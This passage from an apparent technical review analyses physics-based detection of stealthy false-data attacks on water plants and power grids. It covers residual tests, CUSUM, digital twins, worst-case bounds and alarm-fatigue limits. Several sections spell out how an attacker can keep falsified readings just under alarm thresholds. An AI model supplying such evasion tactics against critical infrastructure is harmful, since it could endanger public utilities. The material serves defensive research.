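*R* is the matrix with the noise variances *σᵢ*² on its diagonal. The residuals are *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, and the test statistic is *J* = Σ *rᵢ*²/*σᵢ*². If the noise is Gaussian and nobody has altered the readings, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of independent unknowns in the state. The earlier example with 25 readings had 25 degrees of freedom because its predictions didn't depend on those readings. Here the estimator computes the predictions from the same readings being tested, which removes *n* degrees of freedom. If *m* equals *n*, every set of readings has a state that fits it perfectly, so the test can't detect anything.

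Li and colleagues describe a three-bus grid that is small enough to work by hand. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle, and a meter on each line measures its flow. One phase angle serves as the reference, which leaves two unknowns and one degree of freedom. The surplus equation is

*P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0.

Suppose the true flows are *P*₁₂ = 0.30, *P*₁₃ = 0.50 and *P*₂₃ = 0.20, in units of a reference power, and each meter has noise of 0.01. An attacker raises the reading of *P*₁₃ to 0.56, so the left side of the equation becomes −0.06. Leaving noise aside, the calculation runs as follows:

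1. The estimator spreads the mismatch over the three lines and settles on flows of 0.32, 0.54 and 0.22.
2. The residuals are −0.02, +0.02 and −0.02, or two standard deviations each.
3. *J* is 2² + 2² + 2² = 12.
4. With one degree of freedom, honest readings exceed 6.63 in 1% of snapshots. An operator who accepts that false-alarm rate sets the threshold there, and 12 raises an alarm.

Once noise is included, this attack raises an alarm in about 81% of snapshots. A perturbation of 0.04 instead of 0.06 raises one in about 40%, even though it is four times the meter's noise, because the estimate moves towards the false reading and absorbs two-thirds of the perturbation. The three residuals are equal in size, so the operator learns that something is wrong but not which meter to distrust. Extra meters would help with both problems, but they would not stop an attacker who knows *H* from altering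 several readings together so that the residuals do not change.

### Dynamic models

Static equations relate readings taken at the same moment. A dynamic model also uses earlier readings and control commands, which matters when the plant responds slowly. In SWaT's dosing stage, acid takes time to mix. Urbina and colleagues modelled the pH as falling by 0.1 per time step from 35 steps after the acid pump switches on, and rising by 0.1 per step from 20 steps after it switches off. Without these delays, the model would produce residuals every time the pump switched, even when the sensor readings were correct.

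This model was tested on the two dosing attacks described earlier, in which a PLC ran the fixed control rules. Both a stateless and a stateful test detected the falsely high pH reading. Only the stateful test detected the pump that ignored its stop commands, probably because each residual was small and the evidence took time to build up.

The state estimator formula given earlier uses this kind of dynamic model. In its best-known form, the Kalman filter, the correction *L* depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are.

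### First-principles models and fitted models

The tank's balance is a first-principles model, since its form comes from physics and an engineer only has to supply the area and the flows. It still holds at levels and flows that nobody has recorded. A fitted model takes its coefficients from past data. The simplest kind, called autoregressive, predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of recent ones:

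*ŷ*ₖ₊₁ = *α*₀ + *α*₁*y*ₖ + *α*₂*y*ₖ₋₁ + …

An outsider can fit an autoregressive model without help from the plant's designers. Urbina and colleagues did so with network traffic from a large US water utility, where 106 PLCs reported to one master. But the model doesn't take the commands as input. While the tank is filling, it predicts that the level will keep rising, so even a correct reading leaves a residual when the inlet closes. The operator has to set the threshold high enough to tolerate that residual, which lets an attacker send false readings undetected if their residuals stay below the threshold.

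Urbina and colleagues found that models that used both commands and readings as inputs performed better than models that used readings alone. When commands were unavailable, models that combined several correlated signals performed better than separate models for each signal.

An autoregressive model fitted to old records reflects how the old controller behaved, such as closing the inlet at 0.8 m. If a learned controller takes over and closes the inlet at different levels, the model's predictions get worse even though nobody has attacked the plant. A mass balance doesn't need refitting, because it takes the valve's state as an input. According to Li and colleagues, AI used for forecasting and dispatch can cause a related problem in grids by moving the operating point, so that an old *H* no longer describes the grid accurately.

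One check learns its constraints from data. It searches past readings for combinations that hardly vary in normal operation, such as the loop equation in a three-bus grid. It raises an alarm when a new snapshot noticeably changes one of those combinations. On simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses, the check worked until the meter noise reached about 0.01 in the grid's units. Above that level, normal variation hid the effect of the attack.

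### How model error sets a floor

The alarm threshold has to tolerate both sensor noise and model error, so perturbations too small to push the residual above that combined level go undetected. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) set the threshold for its simulated water plant slightly above the largest statistic seen in runs without an attack. This rules out false alarms in those runs, but not on a day when the model fits worse.

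Three kinds of change make a good model worse.

A process model becomes less accurate as pumps wear out, pipes clog and sensors lose calibration. If the tank's inflow falls from 2.7 to 2.6 m³ an hour and the model still uses the old figure, the predicted level is 2.2 cm too high after 20 minutes of filling. Regularly refitting the model corrects this, but if the new fit uses readings that an attacker has been slowly shifting, the shift becomes part of the model.

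A change of operating mode can make true readings look false. Suppose the breaker on the line between buses 2 and 3 opens in the three-bus grid while demand stays the same. The flows become 0.10, 0.70 and 0, and the loop equation no longer applies. An estimator that still uses the old *H* computes a mismatch of −0.6 and a *J* of 1,200, a hundred times the value in the attack above, although every reading is true. The usual remedy is to switch models when the mode changes, but the check then depends on the breaker's reported position, which must also be protected.

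An unmeasured disturbance can make a correct reading look false. If someone draws water from the tank through an unmetered hose, the level reading falls below the prediction even though the reading is correct. The operator can install a meter on the hose or raise the threshold to tolerate the difference.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same data and stays synchronised with it. A twin can combine all the checks above, and operators can also use it to rehearse attacks and responses safely. Zografopoulos and colleagues list its main difficulties as model accuracy, synchronisation delays and the security of the twin itself, which becomes a valuable target.

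Some digital twins are much simpler than a full simulation. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, built one from four kinds of constraint: range limits, rate limits, agreement between flow and level, and agreement between actuators and sensors. The detector scores how badly the data violate each constraint, takes the highest score at each time step, and then takes the maximum over a window of 30 steps. It also records which violations persist. A language model explains the alarms but has no part in raising them.

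The method is described as training-free because engineers write the constraints from plant documents. The alarm threshold still comes from normal data. It was 0.60 for HAI, a dataset from an industrial control testbed, and 0.25 for BATADAL, a dataset representing a water distribution network. Both systems have conventional controllers. The table compares the twin with two detectors fitted to normal data. An isolation forest looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, and an autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and reproduces anything else poorly.

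| Dataset | Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAI | Digital twin | 57% | 20 |
| HAI | Isolation forest | 98% | 328 |
| HAI | Autoencoder | 100% | 723 |
| BATADAL | Digital twin | 60% | 21 |
| BATADAL | Isolation forest | 100% | 127 |
| BATADAL | Autoencoder | 60% | 2 |

On HAI, the twin raised far fewer false alarms than the two fitted detectors but missed over 40% of the attacks. The fitted detectors caught nearly all the attacks but raised more false alarms than most operators would accept. On BATADAL, the autoencoder caught as many attacks as the twin with a tenth of the false alarms. Kampourakis and colleagues had reused the HAI constraints unchanged, and those constraints suited the water network less well. Physical rules written for one plant evidently need adapting before they work as well on another.

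Without its memory of past violations, the twin detected no attacks on either dataset. This may be partly because a filter discards any alarm shorter than five to eight time steps. The memory also makes the detector slow. Its average delay on HAI is 77 time steps, during which a learned controller could issue many harmful commands.

### Physics-informed neural estimators

A neural network can also replace the weighted least-squares calculation. It estimates the state in a single pass, but the estimate may be physically impossible when the inputs are unfamiliar. A physics-informed network reduces that risk because its training penalises violations of the power-flow equations as well as errors in the estimated state.

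The two penalties have different scales, and a poor balance between them spoils the result. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) let the network adjust the balance as it trained. They used 14,822 attack-free snapshots of a simulated 118-bus grid, then tested the network on false readings designed to fit the power-flow equations and stay within normal residual limits. In the main set of tests, the attacker could change power readings in one part of the grid by up to 75%. Averaged over all the tests, the error in the estimated state was 55% lower than with a fixed balance.

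That comparison covers only neural networks. Falas and colleagues report no result for weighted least squares, the standard method, on the same attacks, so it is unclear whether the network improves on it. The network also raises no alarm. An operator could build a check by comparing the network's estimates with the readings, but the study did not test one.

The network receives only the real and reactive power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, which makes 236 readings for 235 unknowns. With almost no surplus readings, the physical equations can do little to expose a false one. So the network probably resists false readings mainly because it returns states similar to those in its training data. If so, it could also be wrong when the readings are accurate but the grid is in an unusual state, such as after a major line failure.

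## How much damage can an attacker do while staying below the alarm threshold?

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can falsify readings slightly at every step without raising an alarm. How far the plant then drifts depends on the test, the process model, the controller and the plant. The experiments below all used conventional controllers or none, so they don't directly measure drift under a learned controller.

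### Detection rates and attackers who adapt

Besides the two acidity attacks described earlier, Urbina and colleagues launched several random ones. A linear model with a stateful test detected 100% of them, but none was designed to avoid the test, so this result is weak evidence that the test would catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can keep the test statistic just below the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker chooses a smaller attack. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold for both good and bad detectors, so the operator cannot use it to compare them.

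Lowering the threshold does reduce the damage, however. Urbina and colleagues therefore replace the detection rate with a curve. For each threshold, they work out two numbers:

- the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can impose on a quantity that matters for safety, such as a water level;
- the average time between false alarms, which is the length of an attack-free run divided by the number of alarms in it.

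The better of two detectors is the one that allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

Measuring false alarms takes different evidence from measuring damage. Records from a working plant give the most realistic false alarms, but researchers can't attack a city's water supply to measure the damage. They can run any attack in a simulation, but its false alarms are less realistic. A testbed allows more attacks than a working plant and gives more realistic false alarms than a simulation. Urbina and colleagues used all three.

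### What each test concedes per step

An attacker who replaces a reading can choose its residual exactly. Under a stateless test, the most damaging undetected reading is therefore the prediction plus or minus the threshold *τ*. The attacker can keep the reading that far from the prediction at every step of the attack without raising an alarm.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total:

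*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *δ*), starting from *S*(0) = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds its own threshold *τ*, then resets *S* to zero. The allowance *δ* is slightly larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, so without an attack *S* keeps falling back towards zero.

Suppose *δ* is 1 mm and *τ* is 10 mm. If *S* is zero when the attack begins, the attacker can bring it to its limit with one residual of 11 mm. From then on, any residual above 1 mm raises an alarm. Over 60 steps, the residuals can add up to at most 70 mm. A stateless test with a threshold of 4 mm would allow 240 mm.

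A fair comparison of CUSUM with the stateless chi-squared test requires both to have the same false-alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to tune them that way and compares them on a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, all of which the attacker could alter. The paper's CUSUM adds up squared residuals, so an allowance of *b* limits the residual's size to √*b*. The table shows how large a residual an attacker can cause without raising an alarm under the paper's settings, when false alarms occur in 2% of samples. Sizes are in multiples of the normal noise, combined over the three sensors.

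| Test | Allowance *b* | Threshold | Largest first residual | Largest later residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.15 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| CUSUM | 3.45 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM | 6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Chi-squared | None | 9.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

With *b* = 6, the setting that Murguia and Ruths simulated, CUSUM's advantage is modest: the worst lasting error in the state estimate is 1.28 times as large under chi-squared. A smaller *b* would increase the ratio to almost 1.8, but it also permits a larger first step and leaves less room for model error. The squared sum for three sensors averages 3, so if *b* is below 3, *S* climbs until it raises an alarm even without an attack.

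Murguia and Ruths also consider it a security advantage that the attacker must know the current value of *S*, which is never sent over the network. But the attacker needs that value only for the large first step. An attacker who skips that step can hold the squared residual at *b*, which keeps *S* constant whatever its value. In a plant where disturbances die away, the effect of the first step fades, so keeping *S* secret hardly reduces the lasting damage.

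These limits all apply to the residual, and their effect on the plant depends on where each prediction starts. If it starts from the last reading, the deviation can grow by *δ* at every step, so the allowance limits how *fast* the deviation grows. If it starts from a level known to be correct, the allowance limits how *large* the deviation can get. A state estimator falls between the two, because each reading only partly corrects the estimate.

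### The tank and the acidity experiments

In the treatment testbed's tank, Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of the slow-rising kind described earlier, lasting about 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, the tank overflowed unless they set the threshold low enough to cause many false alarms. With CUSUM, no water spilled at a threshold that gave 170 minutes between false alarms.

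The 170 minutes is a rough figure because it is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours without attacks. The allowance is also surprisingly large. Urbina and colleagues set *δ* to 2 mm and took a reading every second, while a tank like the one in the earlier example fills at about 0.5 mm a second. If each prediction had started from the last false reading, the attacker could have frozen the reading and flooded the tank without raising an alarm. The good result therefore probably depended on predictions that still partly reflected earlier, correct readings.

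Acidity is harder to model than a water level because its response is delayed and nonlinear. Urbina and colleagues compared one linear model and two nonlinear models of different complexity, all fitted to data and each used with a stateful test. They ran 10 undetected attacks averaging four minutes.

The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below the damaging level of 5 against the most complex nonlinear model, and less than three against the other two. A linear model had seemed perfect in the first tests, which used attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, so the best one gave the operator roughly two extra minutes. Even that gain came with frequent false alarms, since the comparison covered only settings that produced one about every two minutes or more often.

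### Traffic from a US water utility

The utility's network gave a more realistic test of false alarms. Urbina and colleagues recorded over 200 GB of traffic and extracted the values stored in the PLCs. Only 3.2% of the signals varied continuously, and 91.5% never changed. They used autoregressive models of the continuous signals to calculate what an attacker could do in 10 minutes without being detected.

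Under the stateless test, the deviation an attacker could cause undetected kept growing as the threshold rose to reduce false alarms. Under CUSUM, a stateful test, it levelled off because a higher threshold only enlarges the attacker's first step. An operator with a stateful test can therefore reduce false alarms with a much smaller loss of security.

Combining correlated signals helped under both tests. The team found 4,310 pairs of signals with significant correlations and modelled one with a correlation of 0.9996. The advantage holds only if the attacker can alter just one of the two signals.

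Nobody attacked the utility, so the calculation shows only how far a false reading could have moved from the recorded one. It doesn't show how the PLCs would have responded or what would have happened to the water.

### Grid frequency, and what integral action can correct

A stealthy attack on the tank's pump would have required switching it on and off so quickly that it broke. Urbina and colleagues therefore studied actuator attacks on a simulated power grid that should run at 60 Hz. The attacker changed the power delivered to the grid, while the check received only the controller's original command and the true frequency. Urbina and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew exactly how much electricity consumers would use at the next step.

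CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Including the commands in the model reduced the greatest deviation even more, to about a tenth of what an autoregressive model allowed. This is a large difference in a grid, where a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators.

The controller also affected the damage. Under purely proportional control, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz for as long as the attack lasted. Under PI control, the attack failed in the long run:

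1. The attacker pushes the frequency up, and the controller receives a correct reading that is too high.
2. The integral term adds up the error, so the controller keeps strengthening its correction.
3. The check's model includes those commands, so it predicts that the frequency will fall.
4. To keep the residual below the threshold, the attacker has to let the frequency fall as predicted.
5. The undetected attack shrinks to nothing, and the frequency returns to 60 Hz.

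The attacker could still cause a large deviation for a short time, and short deviations may do the most harm in a grid. Operators also can't simply add PI control to every generator, because several PI controllers running in parallel can make the grid unstable.

In the simulations, attacks that falsified sensor readings had the same long-term effect with or without integral action. A constant sensor offset leaves a tank under PI control at the wrong level for the same reason.

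Sensor attacks are also easier to hide. An attacker who controls a reading can set the residual directly, whereas one who controls an actuator has to predict how the plant will respond. A real attacker would have to leave a margin for error because they would not know consumer demand perfectly.

A learned policy has no integral term unless its designer supplies the accumulated error as an input or gives the network some memory. Without either, it might be as vulnerable to a hidden actuator attack as the proportional controller was. Adding one would still leave it vulnerable to false sensor readings.

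### Why small biases add up in a tank

Murguia and Ruths' bounds on the estimation error apply only to plants in which disturbances die away. A hot vessel left alone, for example, cools towards room temperature, so the effect of any extra heat fades. The bounds don't apply to a tank that keeps every extra litre until something removes it. Control engineers say that such a plant integrates its inputs.

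In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed prove what this difference means for stealthy attacks on linear systems. Let *ε* be the part of the estimation error that the attack causes, and let Δ*r* be the amount by which it shifts the residual. In the notation of the state estimator given earlier,

*ε*ₖ₊₁ = *A*·*ε*ₖ − *L*·Δ*r*ₖ.

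Suppose the attacker shifts the residual by the same small amount, Δ*r*, at every step. For a single quantity whose deviations die away, *A* lies between 0 and 1, and the error settles at a size of *L*·Δ*r*/(1 − *A*). For a tank, *A* is 1, so earlier errors don't shrink and the total error grows by *L*·Δ*r* at every step without limit.

For example, suppose a tank's estimator has *L* = 0.1 and receives a reading every second. If the attacker keeps the residual shifted by 1 mm, the estimate drifts from the true level by 0.1 mm a second. After 50 minutes the gap is 0.3 m, enough to flood the testbed's tank, but the residual is still shifted by only 1 mm.

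The proof uses the ratio of an attack's damage to its detectability, measured as the rise in the average chi-squared statistic. In an integrating plant, this ratio has no upper limit, because the damage keeps growing for as long as the attack lasts while the bias raises the average by a fixed amount.

The paper calls the settled error negligible in plants that don't integrate, but it can be large in slow ones. If a large vessel loses only 0.1% of a temperature deviation per step, *A* is 0.999. With *L* = 0.1, the error settles at 100 times the shift in the residual. Over a working day, such a vessel behaves much like an integrating plant such as a tank.

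The experiments that accompany the theorem used vehicles under conventional control, so they provide little evidence about plants, but one result is still relevant. On a simulated electric car, with detectors set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the two that checked only the attacked channel flagged 0.1% of the attack samples. Three that compared several channels flagged 23% to 28%, because the car's real movement affected readings that the attacker had not altered. From this, ud din and colleagues conclude that defenders should look for disagreement between channels. For a tank, this could mean comparing the level reading with one from a separate pressure sensor at the bottom.

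### Tests that keep the sign of the residual

The chi-squared statistic squares each residual, and the CUSUM formula above takes its absolute value. Both steps discard the sign, but a steady bias differs from noise mainly because its sign stays the same. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a two-sided CUSUM that keeps the sign, with one running total to detect positive bias and another to detect negative bias. Noise largely cancels within each total, so the allowance can be much smaller than the average size of the noise.

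A likelihood-based test compares how probable the whole series of residuals would be with and without an attack. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, derive such a test for plants observed continuously. They show that the chi-squared test loses its ability to detect a steady drift as the time between samples shrinks towards zero. In a very short interval, the random movement is far larger than the drift, so the squared residuals measure almost nothing but noise, whereas the likelihood still reflects the drift.

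Because the defender does not know which attack to look for, Zhou and Hu suggest a generalised likelihood ratio test. It estimates the attack that would best explain the residuals, then raises an alarm if that attack explains them much better than no attack would. They only outline this detector and spend most of their paper designing attacks on a simulated linear system with a conventional optimal controller, so they report no false-alarm rates from a plant.

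For a constant bias, the ideal likelihood test adds up the signed residuals and compares the total with what noise would produce. In the tank example, suppose the residual normally scatters by 5 mm, independently each second. The table shows what happens if the attacker takes longer to reach the same 0.3 m.

| Shift in the residual | Time to reach 0.3 m | Total shift, in multiples of typical noise in the total |
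|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 50 minutes | 11 |
| 0.1 mm | 8.3 hours | 3.5 |
| 0.01 mm | 3.5 days | 1.1 |

This test would easily detect the 50-minute attack, even though each shift is only a fifth of the noise. The three-day attack would be very hard to tell from chance. An attacker who moves ten times more slowly leaves only a tenth as much total evidence, measured by the expected log-likelihood, even though the evidence has longer to accumulate.

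These figures also assume a perfect model. If the model's inflow is 2% too high, the residual shifts by 0.1 mm while the tank fills, the same shift as in the eight-hour attack. A better statistic cannot distinguish the model error from the attack. To stop the error from building up, the operator needs a more accurate flow figure or an occasional level measurement that the attacker cannot alter.

### Physical constraints as a second limit

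An attacker facing several checks has to satisfy all of them at once. Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb (2025), in *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids*, measured how much this helps the defender on a simulated 39-bus grid. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and set the CUSUM and chi-squared tests to the same false-alarm rate. In one set of attacks, the false readings only had to get past the detector. In the other, the resulting state estimate also had to satisfy the power-flow equations and the grid's operating limits, within a tolerance. The table gives the error in the state estimate, averaged over quantities with different units, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

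| Detector | No attack | Attack avoids the detector | Attack also satisfies the grid equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Chi-squared | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The extra constraints prevented most of the damage with CUSUM but much less of it with chi-squared. The reason is unclear, since the attacker had to satisfy the same equations in both cases.

The tolerance may also be too strict for practical use. Albustami and colleagues set it at 0.22, which was the *average* violation without an attack, so an operator using that threshold would get constant false alarms. When the tolerance was loosened to 0.6, the attacker could cause much larger errors.

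A further experiment compared one CUSUM for all the readings with a separate CUSUM for each. With one altered reading, the results were similar. With 50 altered readings, the estimation error rose to about 2 under the pooled test but fell to about 0.5 under the separate ones. The pooled test limits only the total deviation, which an attacker can spread over many readings, while separate tests limit the deviation in each. Separate tests need more computation and probably produce more false alarms, because each test can trigger its own. The study measured estimation error without a controller acting on the estimate.

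### Calculating the worst case

Running 20 attacks on a testbed cannot prove that a twenty-first would not be worse. Control theorists therefore try to calculate the maximum directly. Anand and colleagues write the general problem as

maximise the damage *J*(*a*) over all attacks *a*, subject to the test statistic staying at or below *τ*.

The vertical axis of Urbina and colleagues' curve is one version of this, with *J* as the deviation per unit of time. Other versions measure different things:

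- **Reachable set.** This is the set of all states to which an undetected attacker can bring the plant. The analyst can check whether it includes a dangerous state, such as an overflowing tank. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so most methods enclose it in a larger ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous state, the plant is safe from these attacks, but if it does contain one, the alarm may be false.
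- **Output-to-output gain.** This compares the total squared loss of performance with the total squared residual. For linear systems, a standard kind of convex optimisation can compute it. An infinite value means that an attacker could cause unlimited damage without an alarm.

The damage from an attack has to be measured separately from the signal that triggers the alarm. For example, Anand and colleagues altered the commands to the water supply in a simulated network of seven tanks. A proportional controller and a detector both used the level in tank 1, but the operator cared about tank 6. The signal at tank 1 stayed below the threshold while the level in tank 6 moved far from its target. Adding a sensor at tank 6 would help more than lowering the threshold at tank 1.

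Most of these methods assume a linear plant and a linear controller, so their guarantees do not carry over to a neural policy. An analyst could still estimate the damage by running the trained policy in a simulator and searching for the worst attack that passes the check. The search should maximise harm to the plant, not just the error in the readings. Pushing a level reading as far as possible works well against a PLC that closes a valve at 0.8 m, but a smaller change to several readings might do more harm if the policy's output is very sensitive to its inputs. A curve measured under the old controller would not show this.

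## How many false alarms can operators handle, and what does that do to the threshold?

The alarm threshold has to be high enough that operators can handle the false alarms along with every other alarm in the plant.

### Alarm rates that a control room can handle

Most of the industry's alarm targets come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of plant owners, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists them side by side. In steady running, each operator console should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. An operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process respond. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. An alarm system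 should be in flood less than 1% of the time.

According to EEMUA 191, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after a major upset are "hard to cope with", and with more than 100, operators are likely to give up on the alarm system. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, quotes these figures in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

That fire killed two workers at a refinery under conventional control. The console had recorded 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. As one tower filled with liquid naphtha, an operator temporarily silenced its two high-level alarms. Another alarm, which pointed to the source of the liquid, sounded 22 times in one minute, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it. A real upset caused this alarm flood, so false alarms were not the main problem, but the case shows how easily operators can miss an important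 alarm among thousands.

Monthly averages can hide a day like that, because 1% of a month is about seven hours. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA intends to add targets for individual alarm floods.

### What a check costs when it runs every second

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a check that runs every second with a 0.1% false-positive rate raises about 86 false alarms a day. Two hundred such checks raise about 17,000 a day, or 120 every ten minutes. That is above the rate at which operators can be expected to abandon the alarm system, according to EEMUA 191.

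The target of one alarm per ten minutes allows 144 alarms a day from all causes. In January 2022, a good month, the Toledo console averaged 4.85 alarms an hour, or 116 a day. That left room for 28 more a day, a third of the number that one check would add.

These figures count every flagged sample as a separate alarm. If a residual stays above the threshold for a minute, the check flags 60 samples but the operator may hear only one alarm, so the real number of alarms could be much lower.

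In the earlier testbed results, the CUSUM setting that kept the tank from overflowing gave 170 minutes between false alarms, or about eight a day, which operators could handle for one tank. The acidity checks raised a false alarm at least every two minutes. No control room could use them at those settings, because they would produce at least 720 false alarms a day, five times the target for a whole console.

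If the operator allows one false alarm a day across all 200 checks, each check can raise one every 200 days, or one in 17 million samples. For a stateless test on normally distributed residuals, the threshold has to rise from 3.3 to 5.4 standard deviations. A stealthy attacker can therefore hold each residual about 65% further from zero.

This is a modest sacrifice for 17,000 times fewer false alarms, but real residuals rarely follow a normal distribution so far from the average. Worn pumps and sticking valves produce large residuals much more often than the formula predicts. The operator would have to set the threshold from records instead, and collecting even five false alarms from one check would take almost three years.

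### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Let *p* be the share of samples taken during an attack, *d* the share of those that the check flags, and *f* its false-positive rate on all other samples. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged sample comes from an attack:

P(attack | alarm) = *d*·*p* / (*d*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)).

Suppose an attacker falsifies a reading for ten minutes once a year. That is 600 of the year's 31.5 million seconds, so *p* is 0.0019%.

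| Attack samples flagged, *d* | False-positive rate, *f* | Flagged samples that come from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 16% |
| 100% | 0.0019% | 50% |

When attacks are rare, 98% of a check's alarms can be false at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even if the check never misses an attack. Reducing false positives helps much more than improving detection, because the detection rate can't exceed 100%.

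The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because all 600 true flags come from one attack, while the 600 false ones are scattered over the year. An operator who investigates each incident separately would find one real attack among about 600 false alarms.

Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson described for intrusion detection more than two decades ago. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large intrusion-monitoring centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

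The number of alarms may matter more to operators than the share that are true. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton asked people to pick out target alarms from a stream. They did equally well whether targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the alarms, but how fast the alarms arrived affected their performance. But even 2% is far higher than the share of true alarms in the security centre, and a short experiment can't show how people respond after years of false alarms.

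### Ignored alarms and disabled systems

Operators can start ignoring alarms at rates well below a flood. After explosions killed two people at an Australian gas plant in 1998, investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. That is only two to three times the target. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three interviewees who received emails from a commercial anomaly detector said false positives had led them to ignore the messages.

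People tolerate even fewer false alarms from a system that acts automatically. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) quotes a pilot who thought that a single unnecessary climb by an aircraft's collision-avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off.

A physics-based check may also be out of service when operators need it. On the day of the 2003 North American blackout, the grid coordinator MISO had no working state estimator for most of three hours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes this to human error and to a line outage that disrupted the estimator's calculations, much as a change in the grid made the estimator unreliable in the earlier three-bus example.

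None of these cases involved operators switching off a physics-based attack detector because of false alarms. They suggest that operators would likely do so if the alarm rate were high, but they don't show how high it would have to be.

### What it costs to raise fewer false alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check less often. If 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, checking every second produces about 86 false alarms a day, while checking every 30 seconds produces about three. However, the longer interval can delay detection by up to 30 more seconds.

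**Longer windows.** A windowed chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals from the last *ℓ* samples. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) shows how to set the test's threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate and how the window length changes what an attacker can do. The table applies this method to one channel sampled every second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It assumes independent, normally distributed noise and an attacker who controls the residual exactly. Residuals are in multiples of *σ*, the standard deviation of the noise.

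| Window | Threshold | Largest steady residual without an alarm | Largest single residual without an alarm | Typical time to detect a residual held at 2*σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Never |
| 10 s | 29.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 7 s |
| 60 s | 99.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 14 s |

A longer window greatly limits a steady attack but allows a larger single jump if the attacker keeps the other residuals in the window at zero. It therefore suits a slow tank better than a process that one false reading could damage.

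A persistence rule, which alarm engineers call an on-delay, sounds the alarm only if the residual stays above the threshold for a set time. If the noise in each sample were independent, requiring two high samples in a row would remove 99.9% of false alarms. In practice, false alarms last longer than two samples. In one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay removed only 50% of them and a 19-second delay removed 67%, according to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023). Plants probably have the same problem, since a slow valve or an inaccurate model can keep a residual high for minutes.

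A 14-second delay does little harm in the testbed's tank, where the level rises about 7 mm in that time. On a power grid, a frequency deviation lasting that long could damage generators. An attacker who knows the delay can also send false readings for 13 seconds, return to normal for one, and start again.

If two checks make independent errors, raising an alarm only when both agree reduces 86 false alarms a day to about one every 12 days. But if each check independently flags 80% of attack samples, both flag only 64%, and an attack that disturbs only one check goes undetected. The errors may also be related. A worn pump, for example, affects every balance that uses its flow.

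Another way to combine checks is to add all 200 squared residuals into one statistic. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this gives 86 false alarms a day instead of 17,000. But noise on the other 199 channels helps hide an attack on one channel, whose residual has to reach about 8.3*σ* to trigger an alarm. Separate tests with the same total of false alarms would each trigger at 4.6*σ*.

Operators can set a separate threshold for each operating mode, which ISA-18.2 calls state-based alarming. The threshold can be high during start-up, when the model fits badly, and lower in steady running. An attacker can respond by waiting for start-up. Rare modes also provide little data for setting a threshold.

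Operating modes can change without anyone planning it. In *DAICS*, Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020) found such changes in the public recording of the SWaT testbed, which runs under conventional control. One water-quality sensor read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training week and between 168 and 267 in the test period. A range check based on the training week would have raised an alarm whenever the reading fell below 251. A backup pump that never ran in the training week also started during later normal operation. Abdelaty and colleagues propose a detector that updates its model and threshold automatically, but an attacker who acts slowly might be able to shift both.

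### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

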